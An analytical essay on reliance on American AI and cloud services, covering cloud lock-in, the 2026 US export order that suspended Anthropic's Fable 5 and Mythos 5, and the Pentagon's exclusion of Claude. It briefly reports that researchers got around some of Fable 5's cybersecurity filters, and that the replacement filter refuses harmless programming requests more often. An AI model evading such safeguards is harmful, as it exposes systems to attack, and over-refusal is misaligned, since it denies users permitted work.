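Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. It has written software that distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It also plans to lease chips itself and place them in buildings that other companies power and operate. This would make it less dependent on cloud providers but more dependent on chip suppliers. Its largest equipment leases, worth $161.2 billion, are with the chip company Broadcom and give it access to Google's TPUs.

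### What holds a customer

Anthropic's customers are much less locked in than Anthropic is. Many can reduce or stop their use of Claude with little or no notice, as Kahn points out, and Anthropic is offering discounts to those who sign multi-year contracts. But a customer that could stop using Claude within a week might need years to leave the cloud provider it buys Claude through.

The hospital's contract is the first obstacle to leaving. Cloud providers give discounts to customers that promise to spend a minimum amount, so a customer that moves part of its work elsewhere may pay for services it doesn't use. Start-ups often begin with free credits, which are vouchers for computing. Their engineers learn the provider's tools and build the product with them, so both the product and the engineers' skills are tied to that provider by the time the credits run out. *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe*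 (Saari and Wu, 2026) identifies free credits and learned skills as the main reasons users stay.

Stored data also make it hard to leave. A patient summary is a few kilobytes, so the hospital could send it to any host. But if Claude also needs to search old records and scans, running the model near them is easier and faster. Copying a large archive takes planning, and the hospital has to check that nothing is missing and keep both systems running during the move.

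Providers have also charged for taking data out, usually by the gigabyte. At 5 to 9 cents a gigabyte, an archive of 500 terabytes would cost $25,000 to $45,000 to remove. A hospital could pay that once, but the fee is a greater obstacle for a customer that wants to send data between two clouds every day.

Replacing a cloud provider's tools is usually harder than moving data. The hospital's software may rely on Amazon's systems for passwords and permissions, databases, logs and alarms. Other clouds offer similar services, but with different commands and settings, so engineers have to rewrite and test the software's connections to them. In a hospital, someone also has to approve the new system before doctors use it.

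Finally, the hospital may want a model that few clouds sell. It can buy Claude and OpenAI's models on all three big American clouds, so its choice of model no longer ties it to one of them. But European clouds can't offer either. *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) found in June that European clouds mostly offered older or compressed open-weight models. The largest model at the German provider IONOS dated from 2024, while the French provider Scaleway had one that was near the frontier in late 2025.

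European clouds struggle to catch up because they would have to buy the chips before they had the customers. Amazon can use spare chips for its own work, but a smaller provider has to pay for them while they sit idle.

### DeepL's move to Amazon

DeepL, a translation company in Cologne that had seemed to avoid all this, told paying customers in April 2026 that it was partnering with AWS and would no longer process data only on its own servers. It develops its own models in a data centre in Sweden, and had advertised that it processed customers' text on its own servers in Germany and Iceland.

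Many people saw DeepL's decision to use Amazon's cloud, AWS, as a betrayal. According to Kaltheuner and Saari, DeepL needed more than a few servers in northern Europe because its large customers want the same service everywhere and live voice translation allows little delay. Building data centres around the world would have meant taking on heavy debt shortly before a planned stock-market listing. Amazon also brought customers, since companies that already use AWS can buy DeepL through the AWS marketplace and run it alongside their other software.

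This account is plausible, but it is the two researchers' reconstruction, not DeepL's own explanation. They also state, without comparing any offers, that no European provider could have met DeepL's needs. A combination of regional hosts might have worked, though it would have required more contracts and engineering.

DeepL joined Amazon for worldwide reach and access to buyers. None of the usual ties forced it to, because it had its own models and machines. It is still less dependent than a company that has built its product on Claude, since it owns its weights and could run them elsewhere. It will become more dependent if it closes its own servers or starts making most of its sales through Amazon's marketplace.

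### Public training, private hosting

Saari and Wu call a related problem "handover blindness". European governments fund supercomputers on which companies can train models, but give little thought to where those models will run afterwards. A developer might train a model on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, and then hand it over to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which have the capacity to serve it to customers. The public has then paid to train the model, while an American company earns money each time someone uses it.

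Their argument rests partly on the expectation that training will matter less as model progress slows. That looks doubtful, given how fast frontier models improved in 2026. Training is also a recurring cost for frontier developers. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use.

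Even so, a hospital or ministry that uses a model every day depends on whoever runs it, and a training computer can't answer its requests while it is idle or training the next model. Building more European inference capacity would not be enough either. Saari and Wu studied 19 European AI cloud providers and found that many of the largest neoclouds serve as overflow capacity for the American hyperscalers, because few other customers are big enough to keep expensive chips busy.

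### What competition authorities found and did

In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend much of the money their partners invested on those partners' clouds. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch, limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about developers' business. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Microsoft replied that its partnership had helped to create one of the world's most successful AI start-ups and had encouraged investment across the industry.

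OpenAI can now sell through any cloud. Anthropic uses more hosts than before, but it is also far more committed to them. Its non-cancellable hosting and computing commitments were $54.6 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters. That is about a fifth of the minimum it now owes the three big clouds.

In a July 2025 decision on ordinary cloud customers, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK cloud spending and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. It attributed the low switching rate to charges for moving data and technical differences between clouds. It also found that Microsoft harmed competition by making some of its software more expensive to run on rival clouds.

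A low switching rate is weak evidence of lock-in by itself, because satisfied customers also stay. The CMA's case is stronger because it also identified specific obstacles to switching. Amazon and Microsoft rejected the findings and described the market as competitive and fast-changing, and they could point to Google's growth. The decision ordered no changes, but it recommended that the CMA consider in early 2026 whether to designate both companies under a newer law that would let it set rules for each.

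The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers with at most two months' notice. The old provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, but can take up to seven months if it shows that meeting this deadline is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge no more than the switch costs them. After that date, they may not charge for switching, including for transferring the data out. They may still pass on the cost of data transfers to customers that use several clouds at once.

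In early 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft dropped their exit fees for customers who leave entirely. Google later made data transfers between clouds free for customers in the EU and UK who use several at once, while Microsoft offered them at cost.

The Data Act does less about tools and closed models. Only providers of basic computing, such as virtual machines, must help customers get comparable results on the new service. Sellers of more specialised services must provide open interfaces and let customers export their data, but they need not make their software work elsewhere. Providers can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. In 2027 the hospital will be able to take its records out of Amazon's cloud without a fee, but to keep using Claude it will have to buy access from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic.

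## When a government orders a model or service cut off

None of those three sellers could have supplied the hospital with Claude Fable 5 in the second half of June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer in the world. This is the clearest case so far of a service withdrawal under government orders, which many European politicians call a "kill switch". (In the US the phrase can also mean a power to shut down AI that has escaped human control, as in the bill that DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes.)

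### From the warning to the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore offered Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations were to use it to defend their own systems. Fable 5 was open to the public and had filters that blocked most cybersecurity work.

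Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. According to *Investor and Informant*, in the newsletter aicentral, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also contacted officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm Jassy's call when members of Congress asked about it in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told them that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk.

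Amazon was Anthropic's host, one of its largest investors and a seller of competing models. Anthropic later listed this mix of roles as a risk in its prospectus. Amazon's report helped to take a competitor's best model off the market, without Amazon using any of its technical controls as host. Amazon was selling that model too, so it is hard to see a clear commercial motive.

Anthropic had very little notice. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at the company, that officials called at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not meet that deadline. A formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. (4 a.m. Saturday in Paris) users had lost access to Fable 5.

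The letter imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban. Anthropic needed government permission before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. API accounts identify the paying customer but don't show each user's nationality. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

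Anthropic's other models stayed online, including Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest one left, so a hospital that had stayed with Opus 4.8 would have noticed no change. Customers whose software called Fable 5 had to switch it to another model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for hidden uses too, since some tools adopt the newest model automatically. It also warned that a substitute might need new checks under a company's own policies or its industry's rules.

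### Two accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, defended the government. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted reluctantly. Officials called the controls a last resort after hours of talks, according to Fortune (2026). Trust was already low. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had ended that access without any such threat.

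Anthropic says that officials demanded a shutdown without giving details, and that it never refused to fix anything. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the one case in which Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, and all of them, including some much weaker ones, could do the same.

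Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models and that it did not until the letter came. The evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic. Anthropic ran its tests itself, but it gives specific results and names the models, whereas the government has not published its assessment. Anthropic also reports that government researchers who tested its original safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Accounts of who behaved badly that Friday come mostly from anonymous sources, who contradict each other.

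Many observers were suspicious of the export order. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For the next four days, a French engineer at one of these companies was therefore allowed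 to use Mythos 5 even though the French government was not.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, and the company promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also rejects harmless programming requests more often.

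Under the government's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on procedures for current and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

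OpenAI faced a milder version of this. On 26 June it announced that its next models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, would at first go only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Washington had requested this limit but not ordered it. OpenAI called it a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite "optimal". Nobody lost a service they were already using. But OpenAI's cooperation was not entirely voluntary, because it had just seen its main competitor lose two models after turning down a request.

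### How allied governments reacted

Britain asked for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and officials indicated that any relief would more likely apply worldwide. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said everyone in Britain had been cut off from the most advanced AI in the world. The government was calmer in the House of Lords, where its minister pointed out that the two models were also off in the United States and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested them before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

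The European Commission said that such emergency measures should not be discriminatory, according to Newswav's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the order overrode the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Brussels then had to negotiate with the White House to get it back. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) took this as proof that Brussels did not control whether access could be cut off.

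G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more conciliatory, praising American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and arguing that European use of the best models served both sides, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026).

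Other politicians concluded that Europe needed its own models. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several, including former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

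The University of Surrey has since recommended that countries negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This addresses a weakness of contracts, because Anthropic could not have kept a promise of access without breaking the export order. But a treaty partner can also invoke national security, and even Britain failed to secure access in June, although its institute had helped to test the models.

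### Two earlier cases

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's pursuit of Israeli leaders. The sanctions restricted the services American companies could provide to him. That May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

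Microsoft disputes part of this story. It acknowledged that the sanctioned official had lost access to its services, but said it had never stopped or suspended services to the court. Both statements can be true, since the court as a whole kept its Microsoft software, but outsiders can't tell from them who closed the account or how far the court agreed to it. The loss of services is clearer for Nicolas Guillou, a judge at the court who has also been under US sanctions since 2025. According to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), he no longer has access to American digital services.

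The other case involved Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries and is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara as part of its measures against Russia, and a few days later Nayara's staff lost their Microsoft email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that Microsoft had acted without notice, had cut it off from its own data, and had applied European rules to an Indian company that had paid for its licences in India. Microsoft restored access before the end of July and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

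The court closed the case without deciding who was right, so it is still disputed whether EU law required the interruption or Microsoft was being overcautious. No American authority had ordered the interruption. An American provider cut off an Indian company because of European sanctions, so governments outside the United States can also affect foreign customers through American providers.

| Case | Who acted | Who lost access | What they could use instead |
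|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department, by letter | All users | Older Claude models and competitors' models |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | US government, by request | Nobody; most customers had to wait | Models already released |
| Criminal Court prosecutor, 2025 | US government, by sanctions | One official; who closed the account is disputed | A Swiss email provider |
| Nayara, 2025 | EU, by sanctions | One company; the legal need is disputed | Other email providers |

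### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave a general explanation of such cases in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks for money and information look decentralised but tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where others already are. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal power over that hub and domestic institutions able to use that power. Other states can't easily retaliate, because they depend on the hub more than it depends on them.

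Farrell and Newman distinguish the "chokepoint effect", in which a state cuts others off from a network, from the "panopticon effect", in which it watches what passes through the network's hub. A panopticon is a prison designed so that a guard can see every cell. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace the financing of terrorism. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under EU rules, after heavy American pressure.

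Frontier models fit the description of a hub well because a few American companies develop and host them, and the export-control system lets Washington give those companies orders. Washington used this chokepoint in June. The settlement also moved some way towards the panopticon, because Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity on its models to the US government.

But Farrell and Newman's theory is about coercion, in which one state uses a network to make others change their behaviour. Washington demanded nothing from Britain or France in June. Its demands were on Anthropic, and City AM reports that the original aim was to make the company withdraw the models altogether. The order is better described as part of a domestic safety dispute in which allies were bystanders, although it showed everyone that cutting off access would work as a weapon. By contrast, Andrea Renda of the Centre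 for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" of weaponizing American AI against allies.

### The kill-switch argument

People who fear a kill switch usually argue from a single event, but their conclusion, that a foreign government could do serious harm by ordering American AI or cloud services cut off, needs four premises:

1. The law allows such an order.
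2. Providers would obey it.
3. Customers could not replace the service in time.
4. A government might want to give the order.

The legal basis for sanctions on named people and companies is well established, but the basis for a worldwide order against a model is doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. Kessler told Congress that the letter did not need sign-off from other departments either. In the letter, the department cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously covers a user such as a British hospital.

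Using a model over a network may not be an export at all. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, but someone who sends Claude a question receives only an answer, not the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, a step that would have been largely unnecessary if the controls already applied.

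The government has some counterarguments. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. Foreign developers can also train models on Claude's answers to acquire some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both arguments weak. The letter named the models, not particular answers, and the rules on releases to foreigners already exempt finished software, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

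No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. For customers, it matters more that the order took effect within hours and ended before any judge had ruled on it. Even an unlawful order could cut them off if nobody can get it overturned quickly.

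Anthropic refused an informal request on the afternoon of 12 June, then complied with the formal letter by that evening while publicly disagreeing with it. OpenAI complied with a request without a formal order. Providers may also go further than an order requires, because breaking export or sanctions law carries heavy penalties, while cutting off a customer unnecessarily usually does not. Anthropic cut off Americans whom the order did not cover. If Nayara is right, Microsoft also went further than it had to in India.

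Microsoft promised in April 2025 to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise has some value because a lawsuit can win a quick suspension of an order. But it does not commit Microsoft to keeping the service running in the meantime, and disobeying the order would expose the company's American managers and assets to punishment.

**Replacement.** Here the cases are much less alarming. A customer's loss is roughly:

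loss = days without the service × (daily value of the service − daily value of the best substitute) + cost of switching

Most users of Fable 5 lost little, because they had had access for only three days and could switch immediately to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Legion claimed that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). That is a litigant's claim, and it is hard to believe given how briefly Fable 5 had been available. Cyber defenders had a better case, since no other model matched Mythos 5 at their work. Dozens of security experts, including staff of Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

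An order against a whole cloud would be very different, because a customer that keeps its records, passwords and software on Amazon's machines might have no working substitute for months. If thousands of customers had to move at once, other hosts would not have enough spare chips for them. Nayara experienced a small version of this problem. A company can open new email accounts in a day, but they don't restore its old messages and files. No government has yet cut a whole country off from a large American cloud in peacetime, so the worst case is inferred from how much customers depend on these clouds, not from experience.

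Hosting the service locally would not prevent a cutoff, since an order to the developer applies in every data centre. The French AI and Digital Council also expects that hosting American services in France would give no protection, though it thinks local data centres might help in negotiations with the US government.

Governments' reasons for withdrawals have included fear of a model's abilities in June, anger at a court's investigation in Khan's case, and a wish to put pressure on Russia in Nayara's. No government was trying to stop an ally's hospitals or ministries from working. The French Council itself thinks that a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary office software and cloud hosting is unlikely.

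A government may also gain from a threat it never carries out. If Washington and a European government were in a trade dispute, both would know about June, and nobody would need to mention it. This effect is hard to observe and therefore easy to exaggerate. But Kessler has been fairly open about using the power to threaten companies. He told Congress that AI developers now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary procedure for early government testing.

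The premises are therefore best supported in different situations. A newly released frontier model has already been withdrawn, but good substitutes exist for such a model. A whole cloud lacks good substitutes, but there is no example of a government wanting to cut an ally off from one. A worried customer has to judge how likely it is that a government will one day want to cut off a service the customer can't replace.

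### What the replies answer

The order applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell its users apart. At least for the first two weeks, that is a good answer to the charge that Washington deliberately shut Europe out while keeping the models for itself. It also helps explain why the controls ended so soon, since American customers were complaining too. American organisations were still the first to get Mythos 5 back. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to consider controls that identify users' nationality. Better controls of this kind would make it easier for a future order to cut off foreigners alone.

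Defenders of the status quo also point out that the suspension lasted only 18 days. This shows that the government and Anthropic both wanted a settlement and could reach one. But on 12 June, customers had to decide whether to rebuild their software without knowing how long the outage would last. Eighteen days would be far too long for a service that doctors use every shift. And even after the settlement, Lutnick can bring the controls back.

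Older models kept working, which is the most reassuring fact for ordinary customers. A hospital, for example, can prepare for a cutoff by testing its software on a second model in advance. But older models may not stay available under the next order, because the department could have listed Opus 4.8 in the same letter. Anthropic argued in its defence that weaker models could do everything the government was worried about. If that is true, a consistent government would have restricted them too.

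A cut-off also damages the seller. Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI that could be shut off at any moment, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the order as a warning to foreign buyers not to build their future on American AI. Within a day of the order, the Chinese developer Zhipu announced an open-weight model without regional restrictions, and its shares closed 33% higher the following Monday, according to aicentral. Zhipu must have trained the model well before June, but the order gave it a strong sales argument.

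The prospect of such losses should make governments reluctant to use the power often. It did not stop them in June, though the losses were foreseeable. The officials who made the decision did not have to bear them. The deterrent also depends on customers being able to leave. A cut-off would hurt customers with no alternative the most, but the seller would lose little of their business.

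## Disputes between technology companies and armed forces

The US Defense Department has found it hard to give up a model. In February 2026 it ordered its staff to stop using Claude. Removing it took about seven months, even though Google, OpenAI and xAI were willing to supply a replacement. Companies can also refuse customers without a government order. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off services to an Israeli intelligence unit, and Anthropic stopped serving companies with Chinese majority owners.

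### How Claude reached the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, mostly through other companies. In November 2024 Palantir, an American maker of data-analysis software, announced that Claude would run inside its platform on Amazon machines cleared for secret information. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, again through partners. Defence contractors also built Claude into their products. The best known is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers find targets. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a direct agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

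Anthropic had little control over a model after delivering it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each model before use. After that, Anthropic could not see prompts, change the model or shut it down. It could limit military use only by training the model before delivery to refuse some tasks, or by writing restrictions into the contract.

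### The two red lines

In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the military's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law.

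Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply essential goods. These threats are hard to reconcile, since a government would not normally force a company to supply something it considers a danger to its systems.

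Amodei refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation about an hour later and signed the formal decisions on 3 March. His negotiator, Emil Michael, had just called Anthropic "hostile" in the memo justifying the designation, but on 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

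### What "supply-chain risk" means

Defence ministries normally use "supply-chain risk" to mean the danger that an enemy will tamper with something they buy, for example by hiding malicious code in a router. The Pentagon relied on two laws that define the term differently. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to challenge the designations in separate courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
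|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, other subversion | The same, plus extracting data and "otherwise manipulate" |
| Must the motive be hostile? | Yes | No, by two judges to one |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |

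In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no hearing beforehand. She made her temporary block on the measures permanent, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

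The majority of the federal court in Washington had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates the product's design, and that the company's reason for doing so doesn't matter under section 4713. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", which is listed with sabotage and malicious functions, should cover only subversive or deceptive acts.

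The majority reads the definition so broadly that it would cover almost any cloud company as well as Anthropic, so it does little to separate dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying, which every large cloud company can do through its control plane. Officials must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary, but the D.C. Circuit gave them a lot of latitude on that too.

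The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the cause was the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this finding, since it tied the designation to the contract terms. But the ultimatum also makes it doubtful that he feared Anthropic would sabotage its own software, because he offered to keep buying from the company.

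### Getting Claude out

Hegseth's February announcement barred anyone who did business with the US military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's main hosts, all sell to the military, so the order, read literally, would have stopped them from hosting it. The government later conceded that no statute supported this part of the order. Narrower instructions issued on 5 March gave Pentagon units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and also banned the products from work under defence contracts.

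Contractors must now keep Claude out of that work, and many have been asked to certify that they do. It is often unclear what the ban covers. Lawyers are unsure, for example, whether it applies to an accounting system that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a contract. According to National Law Review, some contractors are likely to drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven as well as replace the model, because the software contained prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*.

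On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all of Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon did not say it had stopped using Claude until 5 October, more than five weeks after Hegseth's original deadline. Sources told the BBC that Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

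These sources described Claude as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Most of the sources were anonymous, but Michael had an interest in making the move sound easy. The delay is not in dispute. Michael also conceded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whoever supplied it.

Most users of Fable 5 could switch to other models at once when it became unavailable in June. The Pentagon could not replace Claude as easily, even with money and willing suppliers, because it had built Claude into software on classified networks and was using it in a war. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, but its valuation reportedly rose to more than $900 billion after the exclusion.

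### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national-security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing, citing the full court's reversal of three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

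For now the Pentagon, which treats Anthropic as a security risk, can exclude Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other federal agencies can buy it. By 1 December Anthropic was offering its cybersecurity model Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams in the American public sector, which can use it to find flaws in their own systems. They reach it through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

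### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In the American dispute, the Pentagon ended the relationship. Anthropic refused new terms but offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In the Israeli dispute, it was the cloud provider that withdrew.

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Israel's signals-intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

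Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. After the company opened a review, its president, Brad Smith, announced on 25 September that it had disabled certain cloud-storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Israel kept its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity.

Microsoft reviewed its own business records because its privacy commitments to customers barred it from reading the stored data. It found support for parts of the *Guardian*'s reporting, including the use of Dutch storage and AI services. This is good evidence that the unit used Azure heavily, but it can't show what the recordings contained or what the unit did with them. On those points, the public still depends on the reporters' sources.

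Sources told the *Guardian* that the unit had moved the recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, before Microsoft acted, and that it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. An Israeli security official said that Microsoft's decision had not damaged the military's capabilities. If the sources are right, publicity gave the unit several weeks' warning, and it could turn to a competitor's cloud.

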